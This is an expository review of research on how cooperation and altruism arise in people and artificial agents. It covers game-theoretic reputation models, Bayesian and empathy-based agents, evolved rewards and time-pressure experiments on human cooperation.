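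Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a common way of training AI systems on human choices can make the same mistake. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the short stretches of behaviour they are choosing between. If people also consider where each stretch will leave them, the method can confuse reward with long-run value. When each stretch is a single step, it learns the long-run value of every situation and treats it as the reward. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of reward and long-run value.

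They also show that the results can be very bad. In one of their examples, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, to reach a goal worth many points, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 98 steps on average, so that a full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99 points. If the agent mistakenly values the intermediate state at 5 points, it will expect 105 points from a full cycle but 500 from spending those 100 steps in the intermediate state. So it stays there permanently, losing a point at every step. Someone who came to value other people's happiness as an end in this way could keep making sacrifices for it without ever getting the benefits that once made them worthwhile.

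Seymour and his colleagues describe the surrogate goal as the product of optimal inference from incomplete information. The method that Marklund and colleagues analyse isn't optimal in that sense, because it assumes from the start that Alice isn't looking ahead. An observer who allowed for both explanations would remain unsure, as the table shows. To adopt the surrogate goal with confidence, an observer must therefore either have a strong prior or fail to consider the alternative.

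### From inferring a goal to having it

A correct inference about someone's goal is only a belief about that person, and an agent can hold it without sharing the goal. A detective can work out that a burglar wants the silver without wanting it too, and a salesman who learns what a customer badly wants may raise the price. The agents in the cooking game adopted the goals they inferred because Oliveira and colleagues designed them to.

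Seymour and his colleagues give a reason why a person would adopt the goal. The observer watches to learn how to succeed, and has found that success and contented partners go together. Trying to please partners is then a sensible policy for someone who doesn't know why it works, provided it works in most of their dealings. Seymour and his colleagues state this condition as repeated exchanges outnumbering unrepeated ones, but with the payoffs used here and cooperative partners, one repeated encounter in nine would be enough.

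This is a good reason to please partners, but it makes their happiness a means to success. An observer who remembers this has reason to drop the goal when pleasing partners no longer brings success. Suppose he thinks a contented partner in a one-shot game will bring him the usual 18 points with probability x, perhaps by some route he hasn't understood. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 18x to him and defecting is worth 5, so he should cooperate only if x is above 1/9. He will keep cooperating while he doesn't know why pleasing partners brings success, and stop when he understands that it depends on meeting them again.

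The observer would keep the goal after that discovery only if they lost track of where it came from. The habit view suggests how this might happen. If a cached value became attached to the sight of a happy partner, rather than to an action, it would not change immediately when the reason for it disappeared. Without some such step, the inference view explains how people learn to use kindness as a means to other ends, but not how they come to want others to be happy for their own sake.

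People might also adopt others' goals for a reason that doesn't depend on forgetting. In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) propose that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat the preferences of relevant others as evidence about what they themselves want. Their example is patience, the willingness to wait for a larger reward. If they are right, people whose own choices are more variable should shift further towards someone else's preferences. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* applies the same model to adolescents. In the model, a person's taste for waiting is a belief held with some uncertainty, and the effect of seeing someone else's choices depends on that uncertainty and on how relevant the other person seems.

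The same reasoning could apply to generosity. Suppose someone's best guess is that they care about a stranger's payoff 0.2 times as much as their own, and they then meet people who seem to have a weight of 0.8. If they treat each person as independent evidence that is as reliable as their first guess, meeting one raises their estimate to 0.5, and meeting four raises it to 0.68, just above the two thirds needed to cooperate with a cooperative partner in the one-shot game. But someone who was certain that their own weight was zero would not change their estimate. So this could explain how a faint or uncertain concern grows, but not how concern begins in an agent that has none. Whether observers do take on generosity in this way would need to be tested by experiment.

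### Cooperating in case there is another round

The argument from doubt about one's own partner doesn't require anyone to adopt a new goal. The calculation is the same as for habits, except that the frequency of repeated encounters is replaced by the probability the player assigns to the present encounter being repeated. If the partner cooperates until betrayed, the player should therefore cooperate whenever that probability is above 1/9.

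Suppose the player starts from even odds and then notices something that suggests a one-shot encounter, such as a partner carrying a suitcase. If this cue is right 80% of the time, the chance of repetition falls to 0.2. Cooperating is then worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.8, so the player cooperates although the encounter is probably one-shot. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the chance of repetition falls to 0.05. Cooperating is then worth 4.35 and defecting 5.45, so the player defects.

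The player's background also matters. Someone who has lived where nine encounters in ten are repeated would need a cue that is right more than 98.6% of the time before defecting. A participant in the laboratory experiments who comes from such a place might slightly doubt the experimenter's promise that the partners will never meet, and that would be enough for them to cooperate. Whenever the promise is true, this cooperation is altruistic behaviour, even though the player was hoping to gain. It should disappear faster than a habit, because a player who becomes convinced that there is only one round will defect immediately, without having to learn from losses. Evolutionary simulations have examined whether selection would favour people who err on the generous side in this way.

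Doubt about the length of a game can also undo the backward reasoning that stops selfish players from cooperating when they know which round is the last. The number of rounds is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this common knowledge makes cooperation possible.

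### Suspecting that the partner might reciprocate

A player may also be unsure what sort of player the partner is. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, consider two players who know the number of rounds. One, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. In fact, Row may be as selfish as Column.

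Say Column puts this chance at 10%. She could cooperate until Row defects, and defect from then on. Compared with mutual defection, she gains 2 points a round if Row plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 point in total if he doesn't. Her expected gain over n rounds is at least 0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 1, which is positive if n is 5 or more.

A selfish Row can take advantage of her hope by behaving exactly as a tit-for-tat player would while many rounds remain. If he defects early, after she has cooperated, she will know that he isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both will defect for the rest of the game. He would gain 2 points once and give up 2 points in each later round in which they would have cooperated.

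Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the strength of Column's suspicion but not on the length of the game. In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, defection happens only towards the end. With the payoffs used here, their formula confines it to roughly the last 60 rounds if the suspicion is 10%, and the last 600 if it is 1%, even in a game of a million rounds. They note that these limits are loose, so cooperation should last longer than the formula guarantees.

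Column doesn't actually have to doubt that Row is selfish. If she knows he is, but he isn't sure that she knows, he will keep up the pretence and she will act as if she believed it, because both earn more that way.

The result is weaker in a second version of the model, where each player thinks the other might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. In one equilibrium the players cooperate until the last few rounds, but in others cooperation does not last. If only one player's motives are in doubt, both defect throughout. A suspicion that the partner will mechanically repay what he receives therefore supports cooperation more reliably than a suspicion that he would like to cooperate.

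Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in an experiment and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. But like Neyman's result, the model explains only cooperation that benefits the cooperator. A one-shot anonymous game has no later round in which a reputation could be useful.

This reputation-building could, however, mislead an onlooker. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, simulated a game in which an investor receives $20 in each of ten rounds and can pass any part of it to a trustee, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back. Guilt lowers the trustee's utility by β for each dollar she ends up ahead of the investor. Returning a dollar costs her $1 and narrows her lead by $2, so in the last round she will return money only if β is above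 one half.

In one simulated game the trustee's β was only 0.3. The investor sent $15, which became $45, and she returned $30. He had initially thought β was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, but now thought the probability of 0.7 was about 75%, so he became more willing to invest. In later rounds she returned less and he cut back, until she returned more to coax him into investing again. An onlooker who saw only the first round would also have concluded that her β was probably 0.7.

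### Doubt about a whole group

Khalvati, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling other minds*, studied how people deal with uncertainty about several partners at once. Twenty-nine students each played 12 games of 15 rounds in groups of five. In every round, each player received one unit of money and either kept it or contributed it. If enough players contributed (two in some games, four in others), everyone in the group received two units. The screen showed how many people had contributed but not which ones. Participants thought they were playing with other people, but a computer chose the other four players' moves using an algorithm based on human data.

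Contributing benefits a selfish player in the current round only if their unit is the one that reaches the threshold. They gain 1 in that case and lose 1 otherwise, so they can expect to gain only if the chance of being decisive is above one half. But if the other four players decide independently and each contribute with the same probability, the chance that their contributions fall exactly one short of the threshold is at most about 0.42. A selfish player who sees the group this way would contribute only to influence later rounds.

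The model that Khalvati and colleagues fitted to the data describes such a player. The player keeps one running total for contributions and one for refusals, and uses the proportion of contributions to estimate how cooperative the group is. For example, a player who starts with totals of 60 and 40 and then sees two of the five contribute has totals of 62 and 43, so the estimate falls from 60% to 59%. Earlier observations gradually lose weight. The player assumes that contributing now makes the others more willing to contribute later, and plans ahead to maximise their own total.

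This model correctly predicted 84% of choices, and 77% in games that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Q-learning, the model-free method, correctly predicted 79% and 73%. The difference isn't large, but it suggests that people in this task were reasoning about the group and not just repeating choices that had been rewarded. The researchers think people may rely on model-free learning in simpler tasks, where predicting others matters less.

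The end of each game is harder to explain. When four contributors were needed, people contributed in 60% of the first five rounds and 49% of the last five, when there were few or no later rounds left to influence. The model fits this only if it assumes that players plan as though the game were much longer than 15 rounds, for example 50. Khalvati and colleagues suggest that planning this way saves people from working out a new policy for every round, and that members of real-life groups nearly always deal with each other again.

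If so, selfish planners can behave altruistically simply because they don't adjust their planning to the end of the game. But the researchers chose the longer horizon because it fitted the choices better, so the better fit is not independent evidence that people think this way. Someone who valued the other players' payoffs, or who had formed a habit of contributing, might also contribute in the last round. The researchers mainly compared the model with Q-learning and a simple rule based on the previous round, neither of which was a planner with some concern for the group.

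### The Bayesian Reciprocator

In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combined inference about partners with concern for them in an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is another player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that player j has the same kind of utility function. The agent values another player's payoff as much as its own if it is sure that player is a fellow Reciprocator, and not at all if it is sure the player is not one.

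Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He will do so if 3B is greater than 1, where B is the probability he assigns to her being a Reciprocator, so B has to be above one third. B starts at 0.5, and he assigns 0.25 to her being selfish and 0.25 to her being unconditionally altruistic. If Alice then has a chance to give and refuses, he updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. An altruist, or a Reciprocator who still trusted him, would refuse only by mistake. If mistakes happen 2.5% of the time, the probability that she is selfish rises to about 0.93 and B falls to about 0.05, so he stops giving.

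If Bob had refused first, he would learn less from Alice's refusal, because a Reciprocator who thought he was selfish would also refuse. To interpret her actions, he needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. The agents avoid this regress by assuming that everyone who observed an event drew the same conclusions from it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in evolutionary tournaments, in which players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. They first used randomly generated games in which the costs, benefits and number of options kept changing. Against selfish and unconditionally altruistic players, the Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs played at least three rounds together. When pairs met only once, it did well if enough other players could observe what happened, but selfish players won if observation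 was rare. Errors in perception also hurt the Reciprocator, and selfish players won when the error rate reached 7.5%.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with well-known fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, and was the most common type under most of the conditions tested. The cooperative fixed strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions went wrong, but the Reciprocator tolerated error rates two to three times as high. It judges each refusal against everything it has seen of the partner, so it can attribute a trusted partner's occasional lapse to error.

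The researchers argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator, because the only way to behave like one consistently is to adopt its utility function. The tournaments did not fully test this claim. Their selfish player chose the action with the highest payoff in the current game, without planning ahead. Unlike the selfish players in the work of Kreps and colleagues and the trustee in that of Ray and colleagues, it therefore could not build a false reputation.

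The researchers wrote concern for others into this model's utility function, and inference only determines who receives it. They chose the starting belief of 0.5 to encourage initial cooperation, although they report that the results hold for other values. With that starting belief, a Reciprocator will pay 1 to give 3 to a stranger it will never meet again, even with nobody watching. A player whose utility function left out other people's payoffs could make the same inferences about the stranger but would keep the money.

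## The view that concern for others must be built in

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote concern for others into their agent's utility function. Some researchers think that any agent that keeps helping others at a loss to itself must have something similar among its own rewards. They can accept that a selfish agent will learn to help when it benefits from helping. But the more such an agent learns, the more closely its helping should follow its own reward, until it helps only when it benefits.

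### Knowing and caring

Suppose a selfish player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating earns 1 + q less. Learning more about the partner changes q, but the difference is always at least 1, and it is largest when the player is certain that the partner will cooperate. Knowing that the partner is kind, or hungry, improves the player's predictions but gives the player no motive to help. In a repeated game, the same knowledge may lead the player to cooperate, but only because the player learns that cooperating earns more.

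An agent that has learned to value other people's happiness is a harder case. The argument here is that experience can correct a stored value but not a reward. Suppose the observer from the last section, who attached 18 points to a partner's contentment, now has only one-shot encounters. His partners' contentment no longer brings him anything, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the value he attaches to it falls by a tenth each time. After 21 encounters it is below the 2 points he gives up by cooperating with a cooperative partner, and he stops. Someone who found the partner's contentment rewarding in itself would keep cooperating.

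This argument is strong for a learner who can tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones. If he can't, and the two kinds are mixed, the learned value of helping settles at around 18 times the share of encounters that are repeated. It stays above 2 as long as that share is above one in nine, the same threshold we found for habits. So an ideal learner does need a built-in reward for lasting altruism, but a learner whose cues are too coarse to separate the two kinds, and who lives mostly among acquaintances, could go on helping strangers indefinitely.

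A built-in reward could come from natural selection, from a designer, or from a body that reacts to another's distress as it does to its own. Researchers have simulated the last of these in some detail.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man built agents that must keep their energy near a set point. An agent's drive measures how far its energy is from that point, and its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its drive. An agent is therefore rewarded for eating when hungry and punished for becoming hungry.

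The simplest of their three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and decides at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the Partner, who can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, a high-energy agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

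Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

- one that responded only to its own energy
- one that could also see the Partner's energy
- one that couldn't see the Partner's energy, but whose own drive included half of the Partner's drive
- one that could see the Partner's energy and also shared its drive

When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of a 2.94-point rise in drive, or an expected rise of 0.29. A Possessor without the shared drive gets no benefit from passing, however clearly it sees that the Partner is hungry. With the shared drive, passing lowers the Possessor's own drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. If both are hungry, even this Possessor does better to eat first, because eating lowers its drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47.

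The trained agents' behaviour was largely consistent with these figures. Over 20 training runs, Possessors without the shared drive rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy. Possessors with the shared drive kept both agents fed for long periods. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

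A run ended if either agent went hungry for ten steps in a row, but this rule gave a well-fed Possessor no selfish reason to help. The reward was for a *fall* in drive, and a well-fed Possessor could do no better than stay as it was, which earned nothing, so it had no further reward to lose when a run ended.

The second environment was a row of five positions with food at one end and the Partner stuck at the other, so helping meant fetching the food and carrying it to the Partner. In the third, both agents moved freely in a two-dimensional field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. In both environments, agents again learned to help only when they shared the other's drive.

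### What the agents learned and what they were given

In these experiments the simulation gave the agents each other's true energy levels. Animals have to infer each other's states from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man also tested whether the Possessor could learn to do this. A fixed network, the same for both agents, turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor used its own energy and expression to train a decoder to estimate energy from expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression.

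The table shows the average number of steps a run lasted in the row of five positions. Where there are two figures, one is for runs in which the Possessor saw the raw expression and the other is for runs in which it saw the decoded energy.

| | Sees the Partner's state | Shares the Partner's drive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 356 or 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 or 2,812 |
| Untrained decoder | 368 or 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

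A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only saw its state hardly fed it. The other Possessors did considerably better with a trained decoder, although the averages vary a lot between runs. The Partner also survived much longer with an untrained decoder than with no shared drive, and Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation for this.

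The agents therefore learned to recognise hunger in another and what to do about it, but they did not learn to be affected by it. The researchers built that in by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. Because reward is a fall in drive, this is the same as adding half of the Partner's reward to the Possessor's own, which is the simple other-regarding preference from the first section with a weight w of 0.5.

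In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) had already concluded from the same three environments that prosocial behaviour seems to require some motivation beyond an agent's own bodily balance. Their results show only that such motivation was necessary in these environments, where a selfish agent had little or nothing to gain by helping.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a small hand-written controller that did not learn. In a one-step version of the food task, the agent switched from eating to passing once the weight on the partner's distress exceeded about 0.91. At a weight of 0.95, the agent finished with an energy of 0.54 and its partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 when the agent ate the food itself. In a longer task, a weight of 0.25 was enough if staying alive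 used little energy, but when it used more, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue. The helping also stopped when the controller received a scrambled version of the partner's energy, so the agent was responding to the partner's actual state.

Sanyal concedes that with a weight of zero, information about the partner cannot affect his controller's choice. His negative result therefore follows from the design. Yoshida and Man's negative result is more informative, because their learning agents could have used what they saw if it had been useful to them.

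It is also unclear what kind of concern this is. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, an earlier simulation, uses a similar motive, in which an observer catches another's negative emotion and helps in order to stop feeling it. Such an agent would be just as satisfied if it could walk away and forget. Yoshida and Man's Possessor couldn't walk away from the Partner's drive, so feeding the Partner was the only way to lower it. But when the Possessor relied on the decoder, it shared an estimate based on the Partner's expression, so making a starving Partner look well fed, had that been possible, would have served it equally well.

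### How much concern does cooperation take?

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated prediction from concern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoffs as the earlier sections. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions by their expected free energy, which combines how well the likely outcomes suit the agent with how much the agent is likely to learn. In this game, the first of these is the expected payoff. Each agent gives a weight of λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own, so λ = 0 is complete selfishness, 0.5 is equal concern and 1 is complete self-neglect.

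If the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + q and raises the partner's by 4 − q, so it is the better choice when λ is above (1 + q)/5. This threshold is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate. These values correspond to the weights of one quarter and two thirds in the first section. Because the agents choose with some randomness, their cooperation rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping.

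Some agents used Bayes' rule to estimate, as they played, how cooperative, reciprocating, consistent and caring their partner was. Others made predictions with a fixed method based on the history of play. The table shows how often both players cooperated over 100 rounds.

| Partner | Agent's λ | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 0.7) | 0.2 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Cooperative (λ = 0.7) | 0.3 | 11.7% | 13.7% |
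| Cooperative (λ = 0.7) | 0.4 | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| Same λ as the agent | 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Same λ as the agent | 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |

Learning that a partner is cooperative therefore adds very little when λ is low, and only about 6 percentage points at 0.4. Learning makes much more difference when both agents have the same λ. The formula suggests this is because an agent that discovers its partner often defects has less to lose by cooperating, so its threshold falls. At a λ of 0.3, two agents that each expect the other to cooperate half the time are exactly at the threshold. They will both cooperate in about a quarter of rounds, not far from the 19.5% in the table. The learning agents also had an incentive to choose actions that reveal more about the partner, and the study doesn't isolate this incentive's effect.

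The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. With the agent's λ at 0.2, a partner at 0.7 and no learning, both players cooperated in 1.8% of rounds here but in 49% in another part of the study. The formula gives roughly 49% if the agent expects defection and roughly 1.8% if it expects cooperation. The agents' expectations thus seem to matter about as much as their concern for others, and they seem to cooperate less when they expect cooperation, whereas people cooperate more.

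The clearest comparison is between agents that can learn about their partners equally well but differ in concern. Two such agents never both cooperated when λ was 0, but they both cooperated in 95% of rounds when λ was 0.6. That is a lot of concern, since it means each agent values its partner's payoff one and a half times as much as its own.

This much concern is also dangerous for the agent that has it. Paired with a selfish agent, the caring agent kept cooperating and earned 4.99 points less per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. Albarracin and colleagues point out that an agent in the model cannot withdraw its concern, because λ is fixed. They also acknowledge that the model can show the effects of concern but not its origin.

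### Evolving the reward

An early attempt to evolve concern for others shows that building it in is not easy either. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on two tasks. In one, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which brought them no reward. In the other, apples grew back only if the agents left enough of them unpicked. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a small neural network calculated from how well every agent in the group had recently done. The agents learned during their lifetimes, while the network evolved over a longer period.

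The networks evolved to produce selfish behaviour when each agent had its own network, selection favoured agents that collected more, and groups formed at random. On the cleaning task, these groups did no better than agents without the extra reward, and both ended up with no apples. On the other task, they did only moderately better.

Cooperation emerged under two other arrangements. In one, the experimenters grouped cooperative agents together, which worked only if the agents also had the extra reward. In the other, all five agents in a group shared the same reward network, and the network's success depended on the group's total harvest. Groups could then form at random and still do well. In the cleaning task, a simple network evolved that rewarded an agent when others were rewarded.

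A built-in reward for others' success therefore spread only when its benefits went mainly to agents that also had this reward. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocator spread under less demanding conditions. Because its concern for others depends on the partner, it also avoids the losses that Albarracin and colleagues' caring agent suffered.

### Tests in which no habit could form

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that knowing about another's need is enough to make an agent help. But Seymour and his colleagues didn't claim that it was. The habit and inference views both require that helping sometimes benefits the helper, and in Yoshida and Man's first two environments it never did. The Partner could never give anything back, so the Possessor had no reward from which to form a habit of passing food, and no successful helper to watch.

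The two-dimensional field is a partial exception, because an agent that saved its partner might later need saving itself. But each agent had an accident only once in 2,000 steps on average. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a future rescue counted for about 5% of its value. Selfish agents unsurprisingly failed to learn from such a distant return, although people with longer horizons might.

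Albarracin and colleagues did use a repeated game, but the agents in their comparison at λ = 0 looked only one round ahead. Such an agent treats every round as a one-shot game. Suppose instead that a completely selfish agent looks two rounds ahead against a partner who plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. Cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent therefore cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round. But if it plans again in every round, it faces the same choice each time and cooperates throughout.

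The researchers found a similar effect in agents with some concern for others. At a λ of 0.3, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner from 47.0% to 94.7%. It also raised the agent's own payoff from 2.37 to 2.93 per round, so this is prosocial behaviour and not altruism. But Seymour and his colleagues think altruism grows from this kind of profitable cooperation. Selfish learners have also come to cooperate in other settings.

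A fairer test of the habit view would first train the Possessor with Partners who return the favour, and then introduce some who can't. If the two kinds of Partner look different, then on both views a selfish Possessor should eventually stop feeding those who give nothing back, but on the habit view it should take longer to stop the longer it was trained. If they look alike, the Possessor should keep feeding both as long as enough of them repay it.

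The two views conflict less over humans, because Seymour and his colleagues accept that people may also have innate tendencies to cooperate, and deny only that altruism requires them. An innate concern for others could even help a habit of cooperating to form. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe simulations in which simple model-free learners are guaranteed to learn to cooperate if cooperating satisfies both players and is more satisfying than exploiting the other.

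Habit could in turn make up for concern that is too weak to produce cooperation alone. If someone gives a stranger's payoff half the weight of their own, mutual cooperation in the one-shot game is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to them, still less than the 5 they would get by defecting. A habit left over from repeated dealings would need to add only a little more than half a point for them to cooperate.

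## Does cooperation survive deliberation and experience?

If people cooperate with strangers out of habit, they should cooperate more when rushed than when they have time to think. They should also be more generous just after a spell of profitable cooperation, even towards somebody new. If they cooperate only because they misunderstand the game, their cooperation should disappear as they gain experience. Experimenters have tested all three predictions, most often the one about haste.

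### Ten seconds to decide

Most of the tests use the public-goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. In the version used in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018), four strangers each receive 40 pence and decide how much of it to put into a common project. Every penny in the project pays half a penny to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 80 pence, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. But contributors get back only half of each penny they put in, so a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 100.

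In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak added a time limit to a game of this kind. After participants had read the instructions at their own pace, the experimenters randomly assigned them either to decide within ten seconds or to think for at least ten. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, those who had to hurry should contribute more. In the experiment that other laboratories later repeated, the hurried participants contributed 8.6 percentage points more of their money.

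The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of that experiment. Hurried participants contributed 0.37 points less than delayed participants. But 65.9% of the hurried participants exceeded the ten-second limit, while only 7.5% of the delayed participants answered too soon. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis did, hurried participants contributed 10.37 points more.

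This second figure is hard to trust, because leaving out people who broke the time limit can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that a third of people decide quickly by nature and contribute 60% of their money, that the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%, and that time limits change nobody's choice. The average contribution is then 50% in both groups. If we leave out those who broke the limit, only the quick people remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 60%. Nearly everyone remains in the delayed group, so its average is still about 50%. Haste then seems to raise contributions by 10 points, although it had no effect. Studies of response times have found that slow responders do cooperate less, as this example assumes.

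Rand replied that people who ignored the time limit had not decided in haste, so including them dilutes any effect. That is a fair point, but dilution shrinks an effect without removing it. If haste raised contributions by 10 points among the third of participants who met the limit, the whole hurried group's average would still rise by about 3 points.

Isler and his colleagues tried to avoid the problem by getting nearly everyone to obey the time limit. They let participants practise with the on-screen slider beforehand and paid nothing from the game to anyone who broke the limit. As a result, 90% of hurried participants decided in time. The table shows how much more the hurried participants contributed, in percentage points.

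| | Everyone included | Only those who obeyed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (2012) | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication by 21 laboratories (2017) | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Experiment with 90% compliance and brief instructions (2018) | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The two figures in the last row are almost the same, so selection can't explain them. But they come from only about 300 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7.4-point difference runs from −0.2 to 15.1. A rank-based test did find the difference significant. Isler and his colleagues also tried two other sets of instructions. The difference was −0.5 points with a long mathematical explanation, and 4.8 points with an on-screen calculator, which was not significant. They had predicted that the long instructions would make everyone reflect and so hide the effect. A sceptic could reply that only one of the three comparisons was clearly positive.

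The other possible flaw in the design is that hurried people might understand the game less well and contribute more by mistake. The experimenters asked participants which contribution would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. With the brief instructions, only 43% answered both questions correctly. Isler and colleagues therefore also randomly assigned participants to answer these questions in haste or after a delay, and found no significant difference in understanding. If mistakes explained the effect of haste on contributions, the effect should be smaller among participants who understood the game. It looked larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

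### Pooling the experiments

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 67 studies with 17,647 participants to estimate an average effect. Some studies used time limits to encourage intuition, and others used methods such as tiring people beforehand or asking them to recall a time when their intuition had served them well.

Rand separated cooperation that can't benefit the cooperator from cooperation that might. The earlier trust game, between an investor and a trustee, contains both kinds when played only once. The investor profits if the trustee returns enough, but the trustee never gains by returning money. Encouraging intuition increased the unprofitable kind of cooperation by 17.3%, or about 6 percentage points, and had no significant effect on the potentially profitable kind. If intuition simply made people nicer, both should have increased.

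Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, reports that Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including everyone whether or not they had obeyed the instructions. Encouraging intuition raised contributions by 2.2 percentage points, about a third of Rand's figure. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, the effect fell to 1 percentage point, which was not significantly different from zero. The effect of time limits alone was about 0.6 percentage points.

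People told to follow their heart may well take this as a request to be kind. The six experiments therefore can't show that intuition is cooperative, and the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain why this instruction would work when time limits don't.

Rand answered that the new analysis had left out relevant evidence, including trust games and two field experiments in which people had a chance to return a lost glove. With these added, he found a positive effect even without the experiments that instructed people to rely on emotion. Kvarven and colleagues added the trust games but not the glove experiments, and still found no effect. The disagreement depends partly on whether returning a glove is the same sort of behaviour as contributing to a public good. At best, the average effect in money games is very small. If it is 1 point, a single experiment would need more than 50,000 participants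 to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so large effects in experiments with a few hundred people are probably exaggerated.

Haste could still affect people differently even if its average effect is near zero. Capraro reports that haste had no effect in an experiment in India, where cooperation was much less common than in a similar American experiment. In another experiment, haste increased cooperation only among people who were new to the game and trusted those they dealt with in daily life. Both results fit the habit view, according to which haste should bring out whatever behaviour has been rewarded in the past. But Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found that haste made prosocial people more generous and competitive people less so, which suggests that it brings out each person's existing concerns. Neither view predicts Kessler and colleagues' finding that haste increased cooperation when the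 benefit was less than twice the cost, and mostly reduced it when the benefit was more than four times the cost.

Ten seconds may also be too long to prevent deliberation. Participants can think about the game while reading the instructions, and ten seconds gives them time to reason further. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* describes an experiment that severely limited the time for reading the instructions, and people then cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Capraro acknowledges that the limit may have interfered with participants' understanding of the game.

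Dictator games are simpler and measure giving more directly. Most of the experiments that Capraro reviews found that rushing people did not change how much they gave, and in one of them a whole day of reflection did not either. In the final version of the review, also called *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so might put themselves at risk), and dislike having less than others, none of which amounts to an impulse to help strangers.

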